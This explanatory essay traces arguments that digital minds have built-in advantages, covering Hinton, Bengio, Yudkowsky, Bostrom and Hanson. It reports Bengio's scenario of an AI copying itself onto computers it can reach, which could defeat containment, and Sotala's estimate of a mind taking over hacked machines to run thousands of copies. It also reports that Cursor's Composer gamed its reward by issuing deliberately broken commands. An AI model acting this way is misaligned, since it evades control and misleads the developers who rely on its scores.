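# Earlier arguments that digital minds have built-in advantages: Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson

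## The argument Hinton and Bengio made, and the terms it uses

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who both hold the Turing Award, have argued in public since 2023 that running on digital computers gives an intelligence advantages over brains. People can copy it exactly, including its skills and memories, and the copies can share what they learn directly, without having to teach one another. Others had made much of this case earlier. The economist Robin Hanson described a world of copied minds in 1994 and wrote a book about it in 2016. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky listed the advantages that minds in general could have over human minds in a chapter written in 2002 and published in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages in 2014.

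A digital mind here means any mind that runs as software, whether engineers designed it, trained it or copied it from a brain. A brain emulation (also "em" or "upload") is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Hanson writes about emulations. Hinton and Bengio are thinking of trained neural networks, which are programs built from simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number called a weight, and the weights hold what the network has learned.

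Serial speed is how many steps a system can carry out one after another in a given time. Parallel computation means many components carrying out steps at the same time. The earlier writers emphasized serial speed, whereas Hinton's case is almost entirely about parallel copies.

### Software that outlives its machine

Hinton starts from ordinary computers. Manufacturers build digital chips precisely enough, and run them at high enough power, that small differences between two chips do not affect the result, so the same program gives the same output on both. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a 2023 lecture by Hinton, states the principle that software should be separable from hardware. A network's weights are part of the software, so another machine with a copy of them can run the same network, with the same knowledge. If the first machine is destroyed,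 the network survives as long as someone has kept a copy of the weights.

An engineer could give up that principle and use analogue hardware, which computes with continuous physical quantities such as voltages and can run on very little power. A learning procedure could even exploit the quirks of one particular device, but the weights it found would suit only that device. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton's original statement from 2022 that such weights are "only useful for that specific hardware instance", and the computation is therefore mortal. The paper defines the term by exclusion, since nobody yet has a positive definition. A computation is immortal if its program can run on different physical copies of the same type of hardware, and mortal otherwise.

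Brains are mortal in this sense. No two have the same wiring, so the connection strengths from one person's brain would be no use in another's.

Hinton has apparently also concluded that uploading a brain cannot work, which matters for Hanson's emulations. In *Hinton*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer the gears to ascension (2023) reported a talk in which Hinton argued that a system that has learned to use its own errors will not behave the same way once its internal state is copied onto other hardware. The gears to ascension accepted that the copy would be inexact but doubted that this matters much, because one could make a rough structural copy and then train it to imitate the original until the two behave alike. That seems a fair reply if the aim is a working substitute, but nobody has tried it on a person, and it is unclear how good the imitation would get.

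### How copies pool what they learn

Suppose two copies of a network start with the same weights, one of which is 0.50, and then read different data. The first copy's data would change that weight by +0.04 and the second's by −0.01. The copies exchange these numbers and both apply the average, +0.015, so the weight becomes 0.515 in each. They do the same for every other weight. The copies are then identical again, and each also reflects the data that only the other has read.

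For n copies the rule is

new weight = old weight + (change₁ + change₂ + … + changeₙ) / n

In the simplest kind of training, where each change is a small step in the direction that reduces error on a copy's own data, this average is exactly the step that a single network would have taken after processing all the data together. That is why the method works. The copies must begin identical, so that a given weight plays the same role in each, and they must exchange changes often, before their weights diverge. Analogue devices do not meet the first condition. Averaging also dilutes what any one copy learns. If only one copy in a thousand encounters a fact, the first exchange moves the weights by a thousandth of the change that copy computed, and it takes many rounds for all the copies to learn the fact.

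People have to teach instead. The closest machine equivalent is distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. A mortal computer could pass on its knowledge only by having a younger one mimic it this way. Hinton calls that kind of education "a slow and painful process".

Hinton has quantified the difference. In an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections share about a trillion bits per exchange. A lecture summary on the website Stellar Moments gives roughly 100 bits for a spoken sentence, and reports Hinton as saying that digital copies share information "billions of times more efficiently" than people do. These figures are consistent, since a trillion bits would fill ten billion such sentences. The summary also includes an analogy in which a thousand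 students each take a different university course, share weights as they go, and all end up knowing the content of the thousand courses.

The figure of a trillion overstates the gap, though, because it measures the size of the message rather than the amount learned. A page of text takes up perhaps 25,000 bits in a plain file, so a copy that has just read one page can pass on at most that much new information, however many weights it adjusts. Copies would still have an advantage if the figure were much smaller, because a thousand people who each read a different page cannot all know the thousand pages an instant later.

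### Backpropagation and the electricity bill

Two other considerations belong to Hinton's case, and they pull in different directions.

Backpropagation is the procedure that trains nearly all current neural networks. The network produces an output, and the training program measures the error. The program then works backwards through the layers, calculating how a small increase in each weight would change the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. This calculation requires an accurate description of how the network produced its output, which is available on a digital machine but not on an analogue device with unknown quirks. Hinton argues that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for such analogue hardware.

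Hinton concludes from this, and from the sharing, that digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biology. The part about backpropagation has weaker support, because it compares backpropagation with the methods engineers have found for analogue chips, and the brain may use a method that no engineer has found. Chatbots know far more than any one person, but this adds little support, because Hinton explains it by the pooling of thousands of copies' experience. A better learning procedure might also contribute, but we can't tell that from the breadth of a chatbot's knowledge.

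Digital hardware has a disadvantage in energy use. The precision that makes two chips interchangeable uses power, and mortal hardware attracts Hinton because it might save most of that power. CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), the notice for his May talk in Cambridge, "Two Paths to Intelligence", says he will present a learning algorithm for analogue devices, then concludes that digital computation is probably better at learning. By October, Hinton was emphasizing the danger. According to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he was alarmed by the rapid advance of large language models and by the scaling advantages that digital intelligences get from copying and sharing. "My guess is that they will take over," he said.

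### Bengio's version

Bengio's May 2023 blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise* uses much the same material as a premise in an argument about control. Its first hypothesis is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines. Its second is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass people, because of the other things computers can do. If both are true, somebody could build a superintelligent system that pursues its own goals.

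Two advantages support the second hypothesis. An AI system could copy itself onto any number of computers it has access to and combine the experience of all its clones. It could also read the whole internet, which no human has the input bandwidth to do. In Bengio's version of the clone argument, unlike Hinton's, the AI does the copying. Duplicability, the ability to make exact copies of a mind, therefore affects whether anyone could contain the system as well as how fast it learns.

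Bengio also credits the brain with more than Hinton does. He grants that evolution has given it inductive biases, meaning built-in tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others, which current AI lacks. He does not claim in the post that backpropagation is better than whatever the brain does. Hinton treats the energy use of digital machines as a drawback, but Bengio sees their ability to use more power as something of an advantage. He compares about 12 watts for a brain with roughly a million watts for a cluster of 10,000 graphics processors, a ratio of about 80,000 to one, and suggests that the brain's small energy budget may have restricted the designs evolution could explore, whereas engineers can buy more power.

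Bengio made a stronger claim later in 2023. His May post considered the digital advantages of a machine that already learns as well as a human. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* says these advantages would help even if researchers never master all the principles of human intelligence, because computers can exchange trillions of parameters, while people manage only a few bits per second through language. This claim needs more defence than the earlier one. Pooling experience gives every copy what any copy has learned, but it doesn't let them learn anything their shared design can't.

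Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made the argument in two sentences of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They wrote that AI systems can act faster than humans, absorb more knowledge and communicate at higher bandwidth, and that these systems "can be replicated by the millions". The two sentences have no references and don't mention weight averaging. In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined more than 20 researchers in a warning about automated AI research. They now stressed the number of copies, writing that once AI reaches expert level, a single developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers (reported by Stan, 2026, in *The window for action may close*).

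### When more bandwidth may not help

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has argued that limited communication benefits people in some ways. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that also lists copying and shared learning among the advantages of digital intelligence, describes his argument. Lawrence considers the ratio of a mind's internal processing capacity to its rate of input and output. This ratio is high in humans because we can think far more than we can say, which forces us to build compact models of the world and of other people, and to compress what we know into abstractions. A machine that can send everything it has to its copies is not forced to do this, and might never form these abstractions or might form quite different ones.

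The obvious reply is that language models learn from text in which people have already done the compressing. Genewein and colleagues think this works to some degree and leave open whether it is enough. Lawrence's point seems to me to be evidence about what a mind does with its knowledge, which Hinton's arithmetic leaves out. It does not count against the claim that copies can acquire more knowledge.

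Genewein and colleagues caution that watching a recording of someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn to decide well, because the watcher does not see what would have happened after a different decision. They also restrict the averaging of updates to collectives of instances that are alike, and the arithmetic above depends on the same condition.

### What deployed copies share in 2026

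Pooling is routine during training, when many processors work on different portions of the data and combine their updates. Bengio could point to this in 2023 as existing practice. Pooling mostly stops after release because developers usually fix the weights, so conversations with the running copies don't change them. As a result, an AI agent that solves a hard request today "starts from zero" when the request comes back tomorrow, as Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) put it in *Learning on the Job*.

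The reasons are practical. Further training can damage old skills, and *Learning through Discernment* (2026) notes that the lighter methods of updating a language model forget less but also learn less. Updating a released model also invalidates its certification, which *In-Cell Learning* (2026) ranks above computing time as the main constraint. The model's benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, and they no longer describe the model once those weights change.

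The coding company Cursor has come closest to closing the gap. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) from users' sessions with its Composer model, turns the users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it. In a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to avoid bad scores by issuing deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company was discarding such examples. Experience from deployed copies therefore reaches the weights of later copies through a central training run with a test at the end, and the running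 copies do not average anything among themselves.

Agents can also share notes. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes such a memory system, had an agent write a short rule in a shared store after each task, without changing its weights. They tested it on 97 simulated banking requests, against a version that could search the bank's policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. The agent's success rate was 1.6 times the baseline when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct solution after a failure. Two different models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, each did better with notes the other had written. Weight averaging could not share learning between them, because it needs identical networks. But notes in English are a form of teaching, and they pass through the narrow channel that Hinton says digital minds can bypass.

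Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, discusses a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model given a damaged version of itself repairs the fault by adjusting its own weights. If many copies of a model each changed their own weights separately, they would soon stop being identical.

### Whom they credit

Bengio thanks Hinton in the May post for comments on the draft, and in the FAQ he refers readers to a Hinton talk for the argument about bandwidth. The post's nine references include a 2019 paper by Bostrom on another subject, but not his 2014 book or anything by Hanson or Yudkowsky. Hinton's two lecture abstracts mention no earlier writers, but this means little because abstracts seldom do.

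Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson made their arguments earlier, but that does not show they influenced Hinton, who could have reached the idea through his own technical work. *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021) addresses biologists' objection that a brain has no obvious way to copy weights from one place to another. Hinton proposes that networks in different parts of the visual system could teach one another by matching outputs, a method called distillation. This might also explain how a visual system with about 10¹³ synapses learns from only about 10⁹ glances in the first ten years of life. He concedes that distillation is "not as effective as sharing weights". Hinton was therefore comparing the two ways of passing on knowledge two years before the public warnings, but within a single brain.

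## Yudkowsky's advantages of minds in general, 2002 to 2007

Yudkowsky's first argument, unlike Hinton's, was about the speed of thought, and its arithmetic is simple.

### The speed explosion

Suppose that chip designers double computing speed with every two years of their work, and that the designers are AIs running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so they fit the next two years of work into one calendar year, and the two after that into six months. Altogether the doublings take

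2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and computing speed would pass every finite level within four years of the first human-level AI. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this the speed explosion, quotes a version that Yudkowsky published in 1996, and credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Chalmers treats it as independent of the better-known intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent successor, because faster minds need not be smarter ones.

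Solomonoff's own mechanism was rather different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting machines, x for the computing power that a dollar buys, and R for the rate of spending on machine researchers:

dc/dt = R·x  and  d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes computing get cheaper faster. Both c and x start at 1, and A is set so that prices halve every four years with only the human community at work. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of that community's capacity at the starting price, c becomes infinite after 11.1 years. All of this growth comes from adding researchers, since the equations don't make any individual machine think faster. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign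 that the equations break down, and expected at least a hundredfold growth instead. He also described duplicability nine years before Hanson's essay, noting that the first such machine would be expensive to train but the next would be cheap, because its memory could be copied from the first.

Yudkowsky's version drew immediate objections on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that this power doubles every two *subjective* years. History can't settle the second point, because all chip designers so far have thought at human speed. A day later Eugene Leitl (1996), in a message under the same heading, disputed the doubling, arguing that memory bandwidth was hardly rising and that chipmakers would soon reach the limits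 of their printing process.

Some of the work also takes calendar time however fast the designers think. If building each generation of chips always takes six months, the doublings take 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 years, and then approach six months each. Speed still grows quickly, but it never becomes infinite.

In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), Yudkowsky called the argument an illustration of positive feedback and conceded that nothing justified extending the doubling time forever. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he wrote that the scenario would require researchers, customers and investors who all run on the new chips, robots and sensors that speed up with them, and physical limits that are far away. Then a ten-year stall in chip progress would last ten subjective years, which is less than four days of real time at a speedup of 1,000×. He called the scenario unrealistic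 and thought it avoided the interesting question of what smarter minds could do.

### Why "minds-in-general"

Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) mostly presents a theory of how a mind's layers fit together, from code and senses up to concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The comparison with humans comes near the end, in section 3.1, and the abstract of the 2007 published version describes it in the same terms.

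Yudkowsky wrote of "minds-in-general" because AI research had a long record of failed promises, and predicting what AIs would do better than people looked presumptuous. Whether some possible mind could have an advantage over a human one doesn't depend on whether or when a given project could build it. His list is therefore easier to defend, but it contains only possibilities, not forecasts.

Yudkowsky begins with the advantages humans have. People are generally intelligent, with a great deal of evolved machinery, years of experience and 10¹⁴ synapses working in parallel. They probably also had more raw computing power than any supercomputer at the time, neurons with built-in support for recognizing patterns, more design effort behind their simpler parts than a team of programmers could supply, and a long record of working. The advantage in computing power no longer holds. Yudkowsky counted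 each synaptic signal as roughly one arithmetic operation. At 200 signals a second, 10¹⁴ synapses perform at most 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, a rate that supercomputers passed in the 2010s.

Ordinary programs had strengths too. They did not get bored or lose track of a long task, they ran simple steps very fast, and people could reconfigure any part of them. Yudkowsky warned that these strengths might not carry over to a real AI, which he said would be no more a computer program than a human is a cell. Language models support his warning, since early ones often got long multiplications wrong even though the chips running them performed billions of multiplications correctly to produce each answer.

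### Serial speed and new hardware

Three of the ten advantages concern hardware. One is that computers are good at different things from neurons, such as exact arithmetic and keeping a full record of their own operation. Yudkowsky listed massive serialism, the ability to execute a very large number of steps one after another, as a separate advantage. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, or once every 5 milliseconds, and even the simplest human thought requires a chain of neurons to fire in turn. Chips in 2002 could already execute billions of steps a second. At two billion, a chip executes ten million steps between two firings of a neuron.

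A computer can "burn" this serial speed to imitate parallelism by working through many components in turn, but neurons cannot use their parallelism to gain serial speed. The more components the computer has to imitate, the less of its speed advantage remains. If a routine train of thought needs 10,000 chip steps for each neural step, the chip still runs it 1,000 times as fast as a brain would. To imitate a whole brain, one chip would have to visit 10¹⁴ synapses in turn. At one step per synapse, it would take about 14 hours to do what the brain does in 5 milliseconds. Yudkowsky therefore expected a speedup of orders of magnitude only for simple, uncreative deliberation, though he thought an AI's full intelligence might also outpace a human's, given enough hardware or efficient enough code.

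Yudkowsky illustrated the advantage of being able to absorb new hardware with a calculation. In the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, brain size relative to body size tripled, and the prefrontal cortex doubled relative to the size expected in a primate with a brain that large, for a combined sixfold increase. Computing power needs log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 doublings to grow as much, which take 3.9 years at 18 months each, so the hardware grows more than a million times as fast. The comparison covers only quantity, and Yudkowsky granted that intelligence is more software than hardware. He also pointed out that a project need not wait for cheaper chips, since an important result might attract enough money to buy hundreds of times as much computing power at once.

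### A mind that can inspect and change itself

Several of the other advantages amount to editability, the ability to change parts of a mind directly and test the result. People can reflect on their thoughts but not on their individual neurons, and they can't watch themselves form a concept or a memory. A mind with better access to itself could observe and adjust these processes. It could also mix deliberate and automatic thinking, as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov could write a search program whose results fed into his intuition about the board.

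Yudkowsky's most specific proposal is a new sense for computer code. He compared human programmers to a blind painter with no visual cortex who has to work out a picture one pixel at a time. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, compares the missing sense to color vision, which recognizes an object as blue in both yellow and red light, although the light reaching the eye differs. A "codic cortex" would likewise recognize two programs as the same piece of code if they computed the same sequence by different methods. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with this sense might beat human programmers before it matched people in general intelligence.

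Two more advantages come from escaping the constraints of evolution. Evolved drives often conflict with what people now want, and a mind that could edit its drives might turn down its boredom while doing its taxes. Evolution also can't make two changes that are each harmful alone but useful together. The genetic code has 64 three-letter words for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, yet evolution can't give a spare word a new meaning, because the change would disrupt almost everything already written in the code. Engineers can plan all the necessary changes and make them at the same time.

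### One large mind instead of many copies

Yudkowsky used the word "agglomerativity" for the ability of AIs to share thoughts, memories and skills directly, in the form the AIs hold them. He proposed no particular method, though weight averaging is one, and Bostrom later listed memory sharing. He was more interested in what would happen to the distinction between a group and an individual, which he suspected was peculiar to humans. He argued that people cooperate on hard problems because nobody can build "one big human". Six humans have a fair advantage over one, but a single human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. A project might therefore never choose to split its hardware among several AIs.

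Solomonoff had reached a similar view in an afterthought to the 1985 essay. He thought that multiplying a machine's capacity by n should multiply its scientific output by much more than n, because the parts of one machine can use one another's knowledge in full detail, while two scientists have to share theirs by talking.

Yudkowsky's ten advantages do not include copying. The closest he comes is a passing mention of lossless serialization, which means saving a program's state exactly so that a computer can restore it later. Leaving out copying fits his preference for one large mind, but in practice developers run each trained model as thousands of separate copies. Once training has fixed a network's size, the easiest way to use more machines is to run more copies, which can work on unrelated tasks without waiting for one another.

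### Recursive self-enhancement

The last advantage, strong self-improvement, could have the largest consequences. Yudkowsky distinguishes an improver from the content it improves. Human culture grows at an accelerating rate because knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, but the improver, the human brain, has stayed much the same for 50,000 years or more. He calls this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, the content includes the improver, so an AI that becomes a better programmer can use its new skill to improve the parts of itself that do the programming.

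Yudkowsky thought an early AI would be a poor programmer and people would do nearly all the work, so he did not infer that growth must be explosive from the start. Later growth would depend on whether the improvements an AI can find at one level of ability make it able to find the next set. An optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, can't keep improving itself this way because it can speed up its own code only once before it finds nothing more to do.

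Yudkowsky admitted that he had no idea at what point improvement becomes open-ended, or how fast progress would be beyond it. But he argued that it would be a strange coincidence if the limit on all minds fell exactly at the level of the first species able to discuss it. This is a good reason to doubt a ceiling at human level, but a much weaker reason to expect rapid progress above it, because the difficulty of finding further improvements might grow faster than the AI's ability.

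### Sotala's survey and the limits of parallel speed

Sotala sorted the advantages that various writers had proposed into four groups: hardware, self-improvement, cooperation, and the absence of human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Copying was now prominent among them. A person needs two or three decades to become productive, whereas a new copy of a digital mind needs only hardware to run on. Copying also makes a digital mind easier to edit, because it could try out changes on thousands of copies and keep the changes that worked, without fully understanding why. Copies that shared one set of goals might cooperate without the free-riding that weakens large human groups.

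Sotala estimated that a mind able to take over other people's computers could run 12,000 copies of itself. He started from the volunteer project Folding@home, whose 290,000 computers supplied about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.4 billion each. He assumed that each computer would be a hundred times as powerful and that the mind would take over 350,000 of them, the size of the largest reported network of hacked machines. That gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, enough for 12,000 minds if each needs 10¹³. The figure of 10¹³ is doubtful, because Sotala's survey also cites estimates of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ for a brain emulation. At 10¹⁸, the whole network could not run even one emulation at human speed.

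By 2012 chipmakers were improving computers mainly by adding processors, and Yudkowsky's argument from serial speed does not cover that kind of improvement. Sotala used Amdahl's law to show the difficulty. If n processors can share a fraction f of a job, and the rest must run in sequence, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 95% of the work can run in parallel on 1,000 processors, the denominator is 0.05 + 0.00095, and the job runs only about 19.6 times as fast. No number of processors could make it more than 20 times as fast, because the sequential 5% takes as long as before.

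The computer scientist John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems, and that the parallel part grows with the problem while the sequential part stays about the same. Suppose a job takes an hour on 1,000 processors, with three minutes of sequential work and 57 minutes of parallel work. A single processor would need about 950 hours for it. Amdahl's law still limits how much sooner a given job can finish, but extra processors let a machine do more in the same time. Sotala suggests that they might work like a larger working memory for a digital mind, letting it follow more lines of thought and weigh more considerations before a decision without reaching it any sooner. Human organizations already get some of this benefit by adding people, but they cannot make everyone think faster.

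### Seed AI and the systems that came instead

Yudkowsky expected these advantages to come through a "seed AI", designed from the beginning to understand and modify itself. Programmers would build a crude but complete mind from specialized parts, and the mind would then help improve them. He doubted that neural networks could replace such a design. He described them as generic tools that people could train on many problems, and wrote that "Genericity is not the same as generality." He blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the search for one simple process behind all intelligence.

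Today's leading systems are trained neural networks, and they write software even though nobody designed a special sense for code into them. Cursor's Composer, for example, does this for paying users. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that a network trained on enough code probably learns to recognize when two programs do the same thing, which is the job he had in mind for the new sense. If so, training supplied the sense and programmers did not have to work out how to build it, which removes one of the main reasons for designing a seed AI by hand.

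Some of the hardware advantages Yudkowsky listed have mattered more than others. AI projects attracted the money to add far more computing power, much as he described. Serial speed has mattered less, because neural networks run on chips that perform many calculations at once. A language model also produces its answer one token at a time, so adding processors does not let it write later words before earlier ones. Models write much faster than people, but nowhere near the millions of times faster that comparing the speeds of chips and neurons might suggest.

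Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, is harsher about the whole project. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team's AI to pass human level by about 2008 or 2010, and in a 2008 debate with Hanson he still thought that a few insights and little computing power might be enough. Progress has since depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel chose these examples because they turned out badly, and he admits that he has not read *Levels of Organization* properly. Yudkowsky has also disavowed his work from before 2003, which would include the 2002 text. The failed forecasts are good evidence against seed AI as a plan, but they are little evidence about the ten advantages, which he deliberately kept separate from any particular plan or date.

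Recursive self-enhancement is the advantage that changes most when the AI is a trained network. A seed AI would read its own source code, but a network's knowledge is in billions of weights that nobody can yet read as a program, so being good at programming does not make a model good at rewriting itself. It could still adjust its weights through further training, as in the repair experiment by Fan and colleagues, or write the software that trains its successor. Neither method requires the self-understanding that Yudkowsky thought essential. But training a successor takes calendar time, which slows each round of improvement just as building chips would slow the speed explosion.

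## Bostrom's ten advantages and three forms of superintelligence, 2014

Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short answer to a question from the website Edge, named faster artificial neurons, better learning algorithms, and copies that start with everything their predecessors knew. Yudkowsky's list had no entry for copying. Chapter 3 of Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, extends the list to ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software. It also describes three ways in which a mind could greatly outperform people.

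### Five advantages in hardware

| Hardware advantage | Human brain | Digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of components | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | A processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of internal signals | At most 120 meters a second | Up to the speed of light, 300 million meters a second |
| Number of components | Somewhat under 100 billion neurons, which must fit in a skull | Engineers can keep adding hardware, up to very high physical limits |
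| Storage | Four or five items in working memory, and perhaps a billion bits in long-term memory | A cheap phone in 2014 held roughly a hundred times as many bits |
| Reliability and lifespan | Neurons are noisy, and brains tire within hours and decay over decades | Transistors make fewer errors and do not tire |

Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom emphasizes that a brain cannot run long chains of steps quickly. He estimates that anything a person does in under a second involves at most about a hundred neural steps in a row.

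Signal speed limits how large a brain can be and still work as one unit. Suppose that any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. The message then has 5 milliseconds to cross the brain, and at 120 meters a second it travels 0.6 meters. A sphere 0.6 meters across has a volume of

(4/3)π × 0.3³ ≈ 0.11 m³

which is about 80 times the volume of a human brain. For an electronic system Bostrom gives 6.1 × 10¹⁷ m³, the size of a dwarf planet. That sphere would be about 1,050 kilometers across, so its signals would have to travel at 210 million meters a second, or 70% of the speed of light. An endnote confirms that he assumed this speed, which is close to that of signals in optical fiber. At the full speed of light the volume would be 1.8 × 10¹⁸ m³. The gain is so large because volume grows with the cube of the distance a signal can cover. AI Impacts' *Sources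 of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the whole list, but its copy has lost the superscripts, so the larger volume appears as "6.1×10173".

The storage figures are less certain. The figure of a billion bits comes from a 1986 estimate based on experiments on how fast people learn and forget. Bostrom notes that one bit per synapse would give an upper bound of about 10¹⁵ bits, which is a million times as many and far more than a phone holds.

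He also expects digital minds to have larger working memories, which might let them grasp at once what people have to work out step by step. The researcher Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, questioned this in *Superintelligence 5* (2014). Paper already gives people extra room for notes, and nobody knows why the brain's working memory is so small. One member of the group suggested that the limit comes from the amount of computation needed to combine items. If a mind tries every ordering of the items it holds, five items give 120 orderings and nine give 362,880. Extra storage would not reduce that computation, although extra computing power could handle some of it.

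### Copying and sharing are software advantages

The first software advantage on Bostrom's list is editability. Researchers could experiment with a brain emulation by adding neurons to one area of the cortex or making the existing ones more excitable, which would be far harder to do in a living brain. Hanson doubted that editability would lead to rapid improvement. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, quotes Hanson's argument that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it."

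Another of the five is the freedom to add new modules. Seeing takes a massive amount of computation, but it feels easier than geometry because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision. Bostrom expects a mind with similar machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy would have a big advantage over people. Yudkowsky's proposed sense for computer code would be one such module.

The other three are duplicability, goal coordination and memory sharing. Software can fill all the available hardware with exact copies of itself, whereas a human child is born knowing nothing its parents learned. A copy clan, Bostrom's term for a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the conflicts of purpose that make human organizations inefficient. A billion copies of an AI could periodically synchronize their databases, so that each knew everything any of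 them had learned in the past hour.

These three advantages depend on being able to save a mind as a file and load it onto another machine, so even a digital mind that ran at a tenth of human speed would have them. Hinton later started from this same separation of software from hardware. Most of the hardware advantages are differences of degree, but people cannot copy a brain at all.

Bostrom puts more limits on memory sharing than the example of a billion copies suggests. The minds must store knowledge in a common format, and he says that first-generation brain emulations could not easily swap memories. As Hinton later would, he points out that no two brains store knowledge in the same way. He adds that both brains and artificial neural networks probably spread meaning over large overlapping regions rather than keeping it in separate cells. "Swapping data files" is therefore a poor description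 of how today's networks could share, since no file holds a single memory. Weight averaging avoids the problem because the copies start out identical. Bostrom did not describe a method for sharing between networks whose knowledge is spread out in this way.

Goal coordination also depends on what the goal is. Two copies of a program whose goal is to cure malaria share that goal, but two copies of a program whose goal is to keep itself running may have different goals, because "itself" refers to a different copy in each case. Copying a mind therefore does not guarantee the common goal that Bostrom includes in his definition of a copy clan.

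Bostrom points out in an endnote that his conclusion holds if even one of the ten advantages is large enough. Objections to individual advantages therefore do not defeat the argument on their own, but someone still has to show that at least one advantage would be large enough in practice.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for minds that greatly outperform the best human minds across many very general domains. He distinguishes three forms.

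Bostrom describes a speed superintelligence as one that can "do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". His simplest example is a brain emulation on fast hardware. At 1,000,000× human speed, the emulation would experience an eight-hour working day as eight million subjective hours, or about 913 years, which he rounds to a millennium. At 10,000×, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom also imagines such a mind watching a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours, in a passage that Milan (2024) quotes at length in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At 10,000×, the fall would seem to last only about 75 minutes, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one meter.

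Distance would delay communication between very fast minds. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind running 1,000,000 times faster than a human one. Bostrom therefore expects fast minds that work together to be housed in the same building. He also doubts that a humanlike mind could work for thousands of subjective years without going mad or getting into a rut. A mind with a fixed number of neurons would also eventually have to forget something for each new thing it learned.

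A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any present system. Bostrom illustrates it with MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If at least one person in 10 billion is a genius of the caliber of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth's seven quadrillion people would include at least 700,000. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold high, and a 50% increase in the world's population would fall far short of it. The threshold is also relative to the present, which Grace found odd. The human population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, so by the standards of that time humanity may already be close to a collective superintelligence. If something special happens when a machine reaches a certain level of intelligence, we would expect much the same when an organization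 reaches it.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Its advantage over us would be at least as great as ours over chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants. Bostrom argues that computing power alone does not explain this kind of difference, because elephants and whales probably have more computing power than we do. Some people with otherwise normal minds cannot recognize a simple tune, which suggests that recognizing tunes requires its own circuitry. There may be other abilities that no human has the circuitry for, and a mind with those abilities could solve problems that humans could not, however many worked on them.

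Direct reach is what a form of superintelligence can do by itself, and indirect reach also includes what it could do after building the other forms. The three forms have equal indirect reach because any of them could in time develop the technology for the other two. Humans have the same indirect reach if they can eventually build any of the three, but they would take much longer to get there.

Bostrom does not definitively rank the three forms of superintelligence by direct reach, meaning what each could do without first developing the others. Speed superintelligence suits tasks that require a long sequence of steps, and collective superintelligence suits problems that can be divided into parts and checked separately. He thinks quality superintelligence is probably the most capable, because some problems can't be divided this way. For example, he doubts that an office building full of hired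 writers could have produced *In Search of Lost Time*.

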